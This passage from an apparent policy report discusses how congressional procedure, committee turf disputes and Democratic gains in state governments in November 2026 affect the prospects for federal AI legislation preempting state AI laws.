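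Procedure could still delay a bill that has enough votes to pass. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors had split the June draft into 11 bills for different committees, and that in September Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a floor vote in December. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee at the start of December. Some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

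If Congress deadlocks, the state laws stay in force and will probably become stricter. Democrats flipped six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, had warned in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Companies that want a single national rule therefore have a reason to settle for a narrow one soon, because every new state law will give more members of Congress a law from their own state to defend.
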